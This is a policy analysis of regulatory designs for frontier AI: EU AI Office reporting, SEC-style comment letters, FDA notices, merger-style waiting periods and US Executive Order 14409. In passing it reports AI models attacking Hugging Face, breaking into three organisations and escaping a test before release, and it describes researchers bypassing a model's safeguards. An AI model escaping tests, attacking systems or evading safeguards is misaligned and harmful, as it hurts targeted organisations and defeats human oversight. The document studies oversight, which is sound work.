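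The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. According to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler), companies whose models pose systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, and found the office's approach very cooperative before August.

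In September a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told developers to get their models under control. In extreme cases, he said, "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

His remarks followed the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models and a similar incident, in which an Anthropic model broke into three other organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

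*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. Officially, the Commission said it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. It had opened no formal case against either company. It doesn't appear to have published how many model reports it has received.

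The planned investigations face a legal obstacle because the AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but several lawyers doubt that the Act covers such failures. If the lawyers are right, the office has strong powers over models on the market but little power over models that developers are still testing.

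The incidents also raise doubts about whether the office learns about problems in time. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post. The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model.

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, as Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Most of the safety staff have technical backgrounds. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter had called for 100 people in that unit and 200 overall. They warned that staff constantly faced urgent deadlines and that nobody was assigned to track where the technology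 was going. They also wanted higher pay and faster hiring, because the people who can judge these reports could otherwise work for a developer or for Britain's AI Security Institute.

In June the Commission appointed a panel of 60 independent scientists to advise on enforcement of the AI Act (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

### The cost in delayed releases

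Developers often warn that European rules will keep new models out of Europe. In June 2026 GovAI published the best evidence on this so far, *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*. The researchers collected 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. They compared EU and UK dates with those in the US, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay.

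Companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of the releases in the EU and 7 percent in the UK, 68 cases in total. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of these mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially for training on personal data, and models that handle images, audio or video faced more trouble than text models. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any releases.

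That last finding is weaker than it sounds. The Act's duties on general-purpose models applied for only ten months of the study period, and the Commission couldn't enforce them until after the period ended. The finding also relies on motives inferred from public statements, and a company whose product isn't ready may prefer to blame a regulator.

The study found no delayed or withheld public releases in either market in the first five months of 2026. This fits the chapter's design, since a developer that can file on release day, or three weeks later, has little reason to delay a model for the paperwork. The chapter's main burden is probably the testing and writing, which the study didn't measure.

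The same data give a rough idea of the AI Office's reading load. The four companies together averaged about 47 releases a year. If the office received a report on each one and spent 30 person-days on it, as US mine officials did on an innovative plan, the reading would occupy six or seven people full time. Many of those releases were small models that wouldn't need a report. But developers probably release models faster now, and the drafters expected the rules to cover five to 15 companies. A safety unit of 40 people could plausibly read everything, but it would have much more trouble running its own evaluations and investigating two large companies at the same time.

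### When a report arrives on release day

The obvious objection is that the report comes too late. By the time officials start reading it, attackers can already use the model, and if the developer files late, officials may wait three more weeks for the test results. An official who then finds a serious flaw must persuade the Commission to act against a product that thousands of businesses may already be using, which is much harder than refusing a model that nobody has used yet. If the developer has published the model's weights, a recall can't remove the copies that people have already downloaded.

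Defenders of the design can reply that a developer will behave better on release day if it knows it may face consequences later. It has to write down its justification, and a weak one could later be used as evidence against it. It also has to deal with the same officials again within months, over an update or its next model. If it misleads them, it can expect harder questions and may lose the option of filing late. The office can also use the developer's six-month plans to raise concerns about a future model while there is still time to change it.

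The reply works best for a large company that sells access to models on its own servers. Such a company wants to stay in the European market, and it can add safeguards or withdraw a model after release. Anthropic, for example, withdrew two of its models in June 2026 because of US export controls. The reply is much weaker for a developer that publishes its weights or expects to release only one important model.

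It also depends on developers believing that the Commission will act. A civil society letter that Uuk describes urged EU leaders to use every available step, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. It also noted that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and asked for the capacity to check them. The Commission has moved fairly quickly for a regulator that gained its powers in August. But more than four months after the attack on Hugging Face, it was still assessing replies, and by then a developer may have replaced the model.

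### The ten-grid threshold at the AI Office

Suppose the fictional developer has signed the chapter and confirms its framework on the day it announces the release, 14 days ahead. The AI Office has the full text by about day 7. Officials can easily see the threshold of ten power grids, and it looks worse alongside the required forecast of when one of the developer's models will cross it. To answer honestly, the developer would have to say that it doesn't expect this to happen, and any official who read that would ask what the threshold was for.

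The office then has a week to call the developer or demand the test results under Article 91. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that the Commission can also evaluate a model before release, although a serious evaluation would take longer than a week. In principle, the Commission could block the release with an interim measure. But it would need a preliminary finding that the developer had broken the Act, and it might not yet have the test results that would best support that finding. Given the office's pace so far, the developer would probably put the model on sale on day 14.

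The developer must then justify, in its model report, selling a tool that can automate attacks on ordinary companies. If it gets permission to file late, the office may not receive the test results until about day 35. Those results would give the office a strong case for requiring safeguards. A developer that runs the model on its own servers could block suspicious users within days, which would limit further damage but not undo earlier attacks. If it had published the weights, criminals could keep using their copies.

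Model reports would help more against a developer that sets a sensible threshold but tests its model without the usual hacking tools. An official could spot the gap in the test description or the sample transcripts and demand a new test. The first model would probably be on sale by then, but the developer would have to fix the test before assessing its next model.

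## Regulator comment without a veto

An official at the AI Office who spots a weak test in a model report can ask the developer about it but doesn't have to. Regulator comment without a veto makes written questions routine. The regulator reads what the developer has filed and sends questions and objections, which the developer must answer by changing its framework or explaining why it won't. The framework stands either way, and the developer can release its model even if the regulator finds the answers poor.

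A law can require the regulator to comment on a framework or merely allow it to. If comment is optional, silence may mean that officials were satisfied with the framework or that they never read it.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reviews publicly traded companies' annual reports in roughly this way. Its comment letters written since 2004 are public, so researchers have studied them closely.

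### How the SEC reviews an annual report

A company can file its annual report without the SEC's agreement. SEC staff decide afterwards whether to review it, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, requires them to review every company at least once every three years. The Act also lists factors the SEC must consider when choosing companies for extra reviews, including corrected accounts, a volatile share price and large size. The SEC keeps its other criteria secret.

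Just under 300 employees, most of them accountants or lawyers, cover more than 7,400 companies. The SEC Office of Inspector General's audit *Improved Documentation and Guidance Can Help Strengthen Corporation Finance's Disclosure Review Program* (2025) found that the staff completed 6,695 annual report reviews in fiscal years 2023 and 2024 and met the three-year minimum. But it also found that only one of the nine industry offices consistently recorded why it had picked a company for an extra review.

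SEC staff may read the whole report, only the financial statements, or the passages on a particular issue. If something looks wrong or unclear, they send a comment letter, which can ask for an explanation, a correction, or a change in the next report. Ryans (2021) explains in *Textual Classification of SEC Comment Letters* that staff ask for a reply within ten days, although a company can get an extension.

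The company answers each comment in writing. It can argue that it was right, and according to the SEC's *Filing Review Process* (2019), an explanation alone often resolves the matter. It can also ask more senior officials to reconsider. Staff may send further comments, and once they have no more, they confirm in writing that the review is complete. Reviews took about 48 days on average in the review years 2019 to 2023, according to Deloitte's *Comment Letters per Review and Days to Complete a Review*.

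The SEC then publishes both sides' letters, no sooner than 20 business days after the review ends, but it can take much longer. Dunshee (2026), in *Corp Fin's Disclosure Review Program*, reported that publication was running about five months behind in March, partly because staff had to remove personal information from the letters.

If a dispute stays open, a larger company must describe the unresolved comments in its next annual report, provided staff sent them at least 180 days before the end of the financial year. The rule, which the legal training organisation PLI reproduces, covers only comments that the company itself believes are material, and the company may include its own position. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) proposes simplifying the company classes that determine who has this duty, so the rule may come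 to cover a different set of companies.

Staff can't reject an annual report during this process. If they think it is false, they can refer it to the SEC's enforcement lawyers, who would have to prove a breach of the law.

According to Audit Analytics' *SEC Comment Letters Every Analyst Should Read*, if a company doesn't answer, the SEC typically warns that it will end the review and publish its comments. In *Comment Letters with No Response*, Audit Analytics counts 982 companies that have received letters about missing or incomplete replies since December 2004. Most were small, foreign or traded outside the main exchanges. Another reason for companies to reply is that the SEC won't clear their next share offering until it has resolved all its comments.

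### Share offerings and the 2025 shutdown

A company that wants to sell new shares to the public must first file a registration statement describing itself and the offer. Under the Securities Act of 1933, the statement takes effect 20 days after filing unless the SEC steps in, so the legal default favours the company.

In practice, companies nearly always give up that default by adding a "delaying amendment", which postpones the date until the SEC declares the statement effective. The SEC does so once the company has resolved the staff's comments. One reason is pricing. Morrison Foerster's *What to Know About the Effect of the U.S. Government Shutdown* (2025) explains that companies may leave pricing details out of a statement that the SEC declares effective. A company that relied on the 20 days would normally have to fix its share price weeks before the sale. Staff therefore hold something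 close to a veto over offerings, although the Act doesn't require anyone to wait for their approval. Staff can also stop reviewing a very poor filing until the company amends it, according to the SEC's *Division to Release through EDGAR Serious Deficiencies Letters* (2018).

The US government shutdown of October and November 2025 suspended this near-veto for 43 days. SEC staff couldn't review filings or declare them effective, so some companies removed the delaying amendment and let their filings take effect automatically after 20 days. On 9 October the SEC made this easier by letting them give a price range. MapLight Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, went public this way in late October and raised $258.9 million, including a private sale of shares. Navan, which makes travel software, followed three days later with a $923 million offering.

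The SEC could still have issued a stop order afterwards. MapLight warned investors that its share price could fall sharply if the SEC did so, or if the company had to correct its prospectus after the sale.

The stock exchanges also preserved much of the staff's influence. *Your Post-Shutdown IPO Roadmap* (Dunshee, 2025) reproduces Nasdaq's guidance that it generally wouldn't list a new company unless the company had substantially completed the SEC's comment process before the shutdown. MapLight had made its filing public on 19 September, which suggested to Ervine (2025), in *IPO Prices After Registration Statement Effective Under 8(a)*, that staff had few comments left, if any. The shutdown therefore provides little evidence about what happens when a company goes ahead against serious objections, because Nasdaq would probably have refused to list such a company.

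The aftermath was worse for annual reports. More than 1,000 registration statements had piled up by the time the government reopened, and new filers waited about 70 days for their first comments. Staff cut the wait to about 30 days by March 2026 by pausing annual report reviews, which they have since restarted at a lower volume. Companies waiting to sell shares will complain if comments are late, but hardly any company minds if its annual report goes unread.

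### Companies' responses to comment letters

SEC staff reviewed about 3,400 companies in fiscal year 2024 and sent comment letters to only about a quarter of them, according to Deloitte's *SEC comment letter industry insights and trends*. Letters used to be more common. Ryans cites research by Bozanic, Dietrich and Johnson (2017) showing that in most years more than half of reviews produced one.

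Cassell, Dreher and Myers (2013), in *Reviewing the SEC's Review Process*, found that companies were more likely to get a letter if they were unprofitable, complex or poorly governed, or used a small audit firm. Such companies also received more comments and spent more resolving them. Accounting questions were the most expensive, largely because disputes over how to classify an item or estimate its fair value took longer to settle. A dispute over whether a cyber test supports a developer's risk estimate would also depend on expert judgment, so it would probably need several rounds too.

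The letters change what companies disclose. Johnston and Petacchi found in *Regulatory Oversight of Financial Reporting* (2017) that companies immediately amended their filings in more than 17 percent of cases. After the review, share prices reacted more strongly to earnings announcements, a sign that investors trusted the figures more, and trading costs attributable to fear of better-informed traders fell. The companies hadn't increased their voluntary disclosures, so that can't explain these market changes. Bozanic and his co-authors also linked the letters to changes in disclosure.

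Ryans found, however, that trust in earnings rose mainly after innocuous letters, which showed no signs of a serious problem. Investors may have taken a mild letter as a sign that the filing was sound, in which case part of the benefit came from reassurance and not from better reporting. The SEC says that its review doesn't guarantee that a filing is accurate. An AI developer would be tempted to advertise a short, friendly letter anyway, and readers might trust its framework more even if the text hadn't changed.

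The serious letters helped predict restatements, which are formal corrections of past accounts. Ryans trained a program to recognise letters worded like earlier ones that had preceded a restatement. After allowing for other known predictors, a restatement was about 30 percent more likely than average when the program flagged a letter.

Publishing the letters seems to matter a great deal. Duro, Heese and Ormazabal compared reviews from before 2004, when the letters stayed private, with later public ones. According to Audit Analytics' *Literature Review*, the market's response to earnings was 10 percent stronger in the year after a public review began, while private reviews made no difference. Sarbanes-Oxley was also changing company accounts during this period, which may explain some of the gap. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that questioning AI developers privately will be enough.

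Brown, Tian and Tucker (2018), in *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure*, found that companies that received no letter also revised their descriptions of risk after the SEC wrote to industry leaders and other peers. A regulator overseeing twelve AI developers could use this effect, since one published letter about a weak threshold would reach all of them. But Duro and his co-authors pointed out in a post for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that letters can also help companies guess what officials care about. A developer that knew the regulator was asking about cyber tests might take less care over biological ones.

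The effect extends beyond accounting. *SEC Oversight on Climate-Related Disclosures*, by Cong, Li and colleagues, finds that companies that received SEC letters about climate change in 2021 and 2022 said more about climate risks in later annual reports. The increase was larger for companies whose share price had fallen further when the SEC published the letter.

However, companies can improve their disclosure without improving their conduct. Managers can raise a year's reported profit through accounting choices, such as drawing on reserves saved from better years, or through business decisions, such as postponing research. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *An Examination of Changes in Earnings Management after Receiving SEC Comment Letters* (2016) describes a study of both methods. Ryans reports that, after receiving a letter, companies made less use of accounting choices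 and more use of business decisions. An AI developer could likewise fix the test that the regulator asked about and loosen a different one.

### Busy and inconsistent reviewers

Offerings come in waves. Ege, Glenn and Robinson (2019), in *Unexpected SEC Resource Constraints and Comment Letter Quality*, found that comment letters about periodic reports were of lower quality when staff had an abnormally large number of offerings and acquisitions to review. Investors also trusted reported earnings less after those letters than after letters from quieter periods.

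*How Busyness Influences SEC Compliance Activities* (Gunny and Hermis, 2019) is more reassuring. It examines the annual rush that occurs because more than 70 percent of companies end their financial year in December. Busy SEC staff sent fewer letters and sent them later, but they concentrated on the most severe cases, and Gunny and Hermis found no evidence that staff missed more of the serious problems.

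The two results may both be right, since an office can plan for a rush that arrives every spring but not for a sudden wave of deals. AI releases are more like the deals, because developers choose their own dates and often respond to one another's launches. Several model reports could therefore arrive in the same week.

Do and Zhang (2017), in *Styles of regulators*, found that individual SEC employees had distinct styles, with "surprisingly large" effects on the content of their letters, the cost of replying and the quality of later reports. If only a few people in an AI office can assess a cyber test, a developer's treatment might depend heavily on which of them gets its file.

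### "No questions" about food ingredients

The SEC checks whether a company has described itself properly, and says that it doesn't judge the merits of any transaction. A similar review of safety frameworks could miss a bad threshold that was accurately described. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes closer to judging adequacy when it reviews food ingredients, because its scientists look at the evidence that an ingredient is safe.

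A new food additive normally needs the FDA's approval before anyone can sell it. But the law exempts substances that qualified experts generally recognise as safe, and it lets companies decide for themselves whether an ingredient meets that standard. A company may then notify the FDA and send its evidence, but it doesn't have to.

If a company submits a notice, the FDA aims to reply within 180 days, which it can extend by 90. The FDA may reply that it has "no questions" about the company's conclusion, while adding that it has not reached its own, or that the notice doesn't provide a sufficient basis for the conclusion. The company can also ask the FDA to stop evaluating the notice, which lets it withdraw when the FDA raises difficult questions. The FDA publishes the notices and its replies.

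The company can legally sell the ingredient while it waits. An unfavourable letter does not ban the ingredient, but it makes public that the FDA may treat it as an unapproved additive and act against it. Many food manufacturers also want to see a "no questions" letter before they buy, even though no law requires one.

The obvious weakness is that notice is voluntary. In 2014 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, identified 275 chemicals from 56 companies that appeared to be on the market because of safety decisions the companies had never disclosed. In 2022 almost 400 people reported falling ill after eating a frozen lentil dish, and more than 130 went to hospital. The FDA had never reviewed one of the dish's ingredients, tara flour, a protein made from the seeds of a South American tree. Two years later the FDA concluded that tara flour did not meet the safety standard,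 although it has not proved that the flour caused the illnesses. In March 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told the FDA to explore rules that would require companies to notify it of these decisions.

AI developers would presumably treat a voluntary system the same way. Those confident in their evidence would submit it, and those with something to hide would not.

### Comments on AI frameworks and models

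Governments already comment on AI models informally. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models and suggest safety improvements. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the Center had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that, combined with another attack, could let an outsider take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

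This case shows comment without a veto at its best. Skilled officials made a specific finding, and OpenAI quickly fixed the flaws. But the flaws were embarrassing and apparently cheap to fix, so OpenAI had good reason to listen. Acting on a comment that a threshold is too high could cost a developer months of sales, and a voluntary agreement does not require the developer to respond.

Neither California, New York nor the EU requires officials to comment on a framework. The EU and New York do have some of what a formal system would need:

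| Element | SEC review of annual reports | EU AI Office | New York's new office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | Staff ask for a reply within ten days | Developers must answer formal requests | Developers must name a contact for inquiries, but the Act doesn't require an answer |
| Publication | Both sides' letters, after the review | None required | None required |
| Standard behind the questions | Accounting and disclosure rules | Duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks | Duty to describe a framework and follow it |

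The AI Office is closest to this design. It could begin by sending every developer written comments on its framework, and use its formal powers if the answers were evasive. To get the benefit that Duro and his co-authors found, it would also have to publish the exchange, after removing trade secrets and details useful to attackers.

New York's office would find this harder. Even if it used its rulemaking power to require answers, its questions would rest on a duty to describe, which gives officials little ground to object that a threshold is too high. Without an equivalent of the accounting standards that SEC accountants can tell a company its figures break, an AI official can only tell a developer that its judgment looks poor, and the developer can disagree.

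An AI regulator should also publish its questions when it sends them, or at least before the release, rather than after a delay, as the SEC does. That delay already causes problems with share offerings by listed companies. George Mason University's *Is the SEC slow-releasing market-moving information?* (2026) describes a study of 2,453 such offerings between 2005 and 2021, of which 458 drew at least one letter. A company in a hurry can start selling shares before investors know what worried the SEC.

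SEC staff members each complete about 17 reviews a year, counting annual reports and offerings, so twelve frameworks would be a modest load even if each review took far longer. As with full approval, the constraint would be finding skilled reviewers, and a developer's engineers will quickly notice if an official doesn't understand the test.

A comment system would also work better if other organizations acted on the regulator's comments. Nasdaq wouldn't list companies with serious comments outstanding, and food manufacturers ask suppliers for the FDA's letter. Banks, hospitals or government departments could similarly refuse to buy a model until its developer had answered the regulator's questions. That would give the regulator some of the leverage of a veto, at least over developers that depend on such customers.

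### The ten-grid threshold in a comment letter

Suppose the fictional developer files its framework and test results on the day it announces the release, and the regulator must comment. An official reads the file in three days and asks what a model just short of being able to take over ten power grids could do, and why it needs no safeguards. The developer has ten days to reply, so it can answer on day 13 and release the model on day 14.

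Even that schedule is optimistic, because at the SEC's average pace the review would end on day 48 and the public would see the letters on about day 76 at the earliest.

If the regulator published its question on day 3, companies would have 11 days to strengthen their defences, and the developer's customers could ask about the threshold themselves. As under a New York rule on thresholds, the developer would have to choose between admitting the danger and risking a penalty for a false statement. But the drafters of a rule have to anticipate the question, while an official writing to one developer can keep asking until the answer is clear.

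The developer might then admit that its model automates attacks on ordinary companies and say that its board accepts the risk. The regulator could publish a scathing response, and the release would still go ahead on day 14.

Comment would help much more if a developer had tested its model without ordinary hacking tools, particularly if it had overlooked them. An official could ask on day 3 which tools the model had, and the developer might be able to rerun the test before release. If the new score crossed the developer's threshold, its own framework would require the safeguards, and releasing the model without them would be a breach that California or New York could punish.

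## Advance notice and waiting periods

Under a waiting period, a developer must notify the regulator before releasing a model and then hold the model back for a fixed time. A regulator that can only comment cannot delay a release this way, even if it raises the right question beforehand. If the regulator has not responded when the waiting period ends, the developer can release the model, whereas under full approval it would have to keep waiting.

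Versions of this design vary widely in strength. Under notice alone, the developer announces its plan and may release the model the next day, so officials learn of the plan but are guaranteed no time to act on it. A fixed wait gives them time to test the model and question the developer, but if they find a danger on the last day, they need some other power to stop the release. If they can extend the wait, they can keep the model off the market while they investigate. Extensions need a limit, though, or officials could block a model by never finishing their investigation, which would turn the design into full approval.

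### US merger notification

US competition law has used an extendable waiting period for half a century. Before that, the government often challenged a merger only after the companies had combined, when they were very hard to separate. It sued El Paso Natural Gas in 1957 for buying another pipeline company and won in the Supreme Court in 1964, but El Paso didn't give up the business until 1974.

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, the buyer and seller in most mergers and acquisitions worth more than about $130 million must each file a form and some internal documents with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice. They must then usually wait 30 days before closing the deal. If they close early, they can be fined more than $50,000 a day.

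If the agency that takes the case sees no problem, it can end the waiting period early or let it run out. If it is worried, it can send a "second request", a long demand for documents and data. The companies then can't close the deal until 30 days after both have substantially complied, which gives them a good reason to hand over evidence quickly, though collecting it often takes months. When the agency needs only a little more time, the buyer can withdraw its filing and submit it again, which restarts the 30 days and may avoid a second request.

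Even after all this, the agency can't forbid the deal. It has to ask a federal judge to block the merger and persuade the judge that it probably breaks the law. Many companies give up before then, or agree to sell part of the business, because a court fight would add months of delay.

In the year to September 2023, companies reported 1,805 deals and the agencies sent second requests in 37 of them, or about 2 percent. The four companies in GovAI's study of delayed releases together put out about 47 models a year, so at that rate officials would investigate about one a year. An AI regulator couldn't expect to let 98 percent of its filings through after a quick look, because a developer's best new model may be able to do something that no earlier model could, whereas most mergers involve companies that barely compete with each other.

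Agencies can challenge a merger later even if they didn't object during the waiting period. The FTC investigated Facebook's purchase of Instagram in 2012 and closed the case without objecting, then sued in 2020 to undo the deal and lost in 2025. In August 2021, when filings were arriving faster than its staff could study them, the FTC began warning some companies that its investigation was still open and that they would be completing their mergers at their own risk. The letters left room for a later challenge, but they also show that a busy regulator may not finish its review before a fixed deadline.

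### Notice before training in the EU

A developer could also give notice much earlier. The November 2024 first draft of the EU Code of Practice asked developers to notify the AI Office before they trained a model with systemic risk. The final Code relies instead on the AI Act's 14-day notice requirement. Training runs take a lot of planning, so a developer will often have to give that notice before training ends.

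Early notice helps a regulator plan its staffing, and perhaps hire someone who understands the kind of model that is coming. But there is nothing to test yet, and even the developer can only forecast what the model will be able to do. The Act requires notice but doesn't make the developer wait for a reply before training or releasing the model.

### Executive Order 14409

The US version began with a draft executive order that President Trump refused to sign. CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* reports that he called off the announcement on 21 May 2026, a few hours before it was due, because he disliked parts of the order and feared that it would hurt American companies competing with China. The draft, which was leaked to the technology site Gizmodo, would have let federal agencies study new models for 90 days before public release. Even under this draft,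 taking part would have been voluntary. Some AI companies wanted a shorter period, such as 14 days, according to a news report carried by The Portland Medium.

Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The order gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development is a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified tests of the model's cyber abilities. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", whom it chooses with the government's help. The order provides that nothing in its section on the framework authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance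 of AI models.

The cut from 90 days to 30 is smaller than it looks, because the two periods end at different events. The draft order's 90 days ended at wider release, while the final order's 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model. The public usually gets a model after the partners do, so the total delay can exceed 30 days, as the law firm Fenwick points out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* adds that the order doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners can have the model to themselves. The order also doesn't settle what happens when the 30 days end, so nobody could use it to work out the first date on which a model may be released if the government stays silent, as a merger lawyer can for the closing of a deal.

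### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

A week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Fortune (2026) reported that on 12 June, three days after the launch, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the US and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

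The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and made it find flaws in software. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. It also said that US officials were among the testers who had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws.

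Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. The government restored some US organisations' access to Mythos on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

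By then, two White House offices had asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before launch. Its source said officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had abilities like those of Mythos.

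OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June, in effect a release subject to terms. In OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company said that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default, since it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including those defending computer systems. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, ran more tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)), and the public got the model two days later. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had made "many changes" during the talks but didn't describe them, according to Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*

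The framework itself came last, and a White House official confirmed on 3 August that it was final (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). More than ten companies reviewed it at the White House the next day. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) reports that it covers only closed models, whose weights the developer doesn't publish. The government shared the details only with the companies present.

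The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the text. On 30 October officials replied that they had found 30 relevant records, 60 pages in all, and would release none. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the official index, which lists a seven-page framework dated 31 July. Most of the other records are messages telling AI companies which partners the government had cleared for early access to a model. The latest message is from 17 September, so officials were still clearing partners after the framework was finished.

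### Whether this is licensing

Critics think the US now has a licensing system for AI models, though the government refuses to call it that. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government's steps together amount to licensing, even though no single step does, because officials now influence what safeguards a model needs, who gets it early and when everyone else gets it. After the action against Anthropic, a developer would be foolish to treat a White House request as optional. The Center is left-leaning, but a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, which favours lighter regulation, also describes the arrangement as "de facto involuntary licensing" (FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026)). It complains that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company has to do to pass.

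The administration denies all this. A White House official told Axios that no permission "is required or granted" and that the company alone decides the timing and scope of a release. The official added that any testing or meetings are voluntary.

The official is right about the law. A developer that ignored the framework wouldn't violate the order, and Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop a compulsory scheme because Congress hasn't passed a law to support one. But Lutnick himself used the word "approve", and OpenAI said it had received a green light. Axios' source said Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved GPT-5.6. The critics describe what happened with these two models better than the White House does. The evidence that every later model has needed permission is weaker, because both cases came from a single month, before the framework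 was finished.

### Leverage from other laws

The order gives officials no way to punish a developer that doesn't participate or releases a model early. Their leverage over Anthropic came from export controls, which long predate the order and don't depend on it. SEC staff have similar leverage when they comment on annual reports, because a company with unresolved comments will have trouble selling new shares.

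Using legal powers created for another purpose works quickly. Anthropic added a new filter and restored its product within three weeks, without a trial or an act of Congress. But export controls are poorly suited to overseeing AI safety. A rule aimed at foreigners also took Fable away from Americans, and the government didn't have to show that the model was dangerous by any published standard. In a merger case, by contrast, the agency has to give its reasons to a judge, and the companies can respond.

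An official can also use such a power for the wrong reasons. The Defense Department had been in a legal dispute with Anthropic since February. The Center for American Progress accepts that the controls may have been legitimate, but it sees this dispute and the secrecy around the framework as reasons not to trust the administration. Anthropic wants a statute that lets the government block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process.

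Formally, the developer can go ahead if the regulator does not respond. But once officials have shut down a model three days after its launch, following weeks of joint testing, a careful developer will want explicit approval. This gives the regulator most of the leverage of full approval without giving the developer a deadline for the decision or a right of appeal.

### What testers can do in 30 days

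A fixed wait is useful only if officials can learn something important before it ends. They can probably measure a model's capabilities if their tests are ready and the developer gives them full access on the first day. Altman and Lutnick's teams needed about two weeks between GPT-5.6's preview and general release, although officials had seen the model earlier.

Safeguards take longer to test because attackers can keep trying for as long as the model is on sale. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a single Nvidia A100 chip to run an automated search for ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards. To match that within 30 days, a regulator would need nearly 1,000 such chips running continuously. Even weeks of testing may not be enough. Government, company and outside testers spent weeks on Fable's safeguards, and then Amazon's researchers found a way past them that worried officials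 enough to shut the model down. If Anthropic is right that the technique was harmless, the testers may have missed nothing important, but then the government had no good reason to shut the model down.

Longer waits would help somewhat, but no length would let testers find everything. It would be more useful to start the waiting period only when officials have a complete file and a working version of both the model and its safeguards. Merger law similarly starts the waiting period at a complete filing. The rules would also have to cover changes made during the wait. A developer that makes the model more capable should have to start again, but one that strengthens a filter should not, because restarting the wait would give it a reason to leave the filter as it was.

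### Models at work before release

A waiting period that ends at release is based on the assumption that the danger begins there. That is roughly true for a developer that sells hacking help to criminals. It wasn't true of the attack on Hugging Face, because one of the OpenAI models involved escaped from a test before it was released, when a 30-day wait before sale wouldn't have started. Such a wait could even increase the danger before release, because the developer can still use the model internally and thieves have another month to steal it.

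Executive Order 14409 covers part of this gap by letting developers approach the government about models still under development, but it does not require them to. After the summer's incidents, Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI called voluntary reports insufficient and asked for "greater visibility into internal deployments" (LawAI).

Starting the waiting period before internal use would be difficult because a model in training has no clear first day of use. Engineers constantly try out unfinished versions, partly to find out whether they are safe, and a 30-day wait each time would stop much of this work. Requiring only notice seems more sensible for internal use. A developer could notify the regulator when it begins to use a new model widely inside the company, include its risk assessment, and keep working. The regulator would need a separate emergency power for the rare case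 where it wanted to stop the work.

### The cost of waiting

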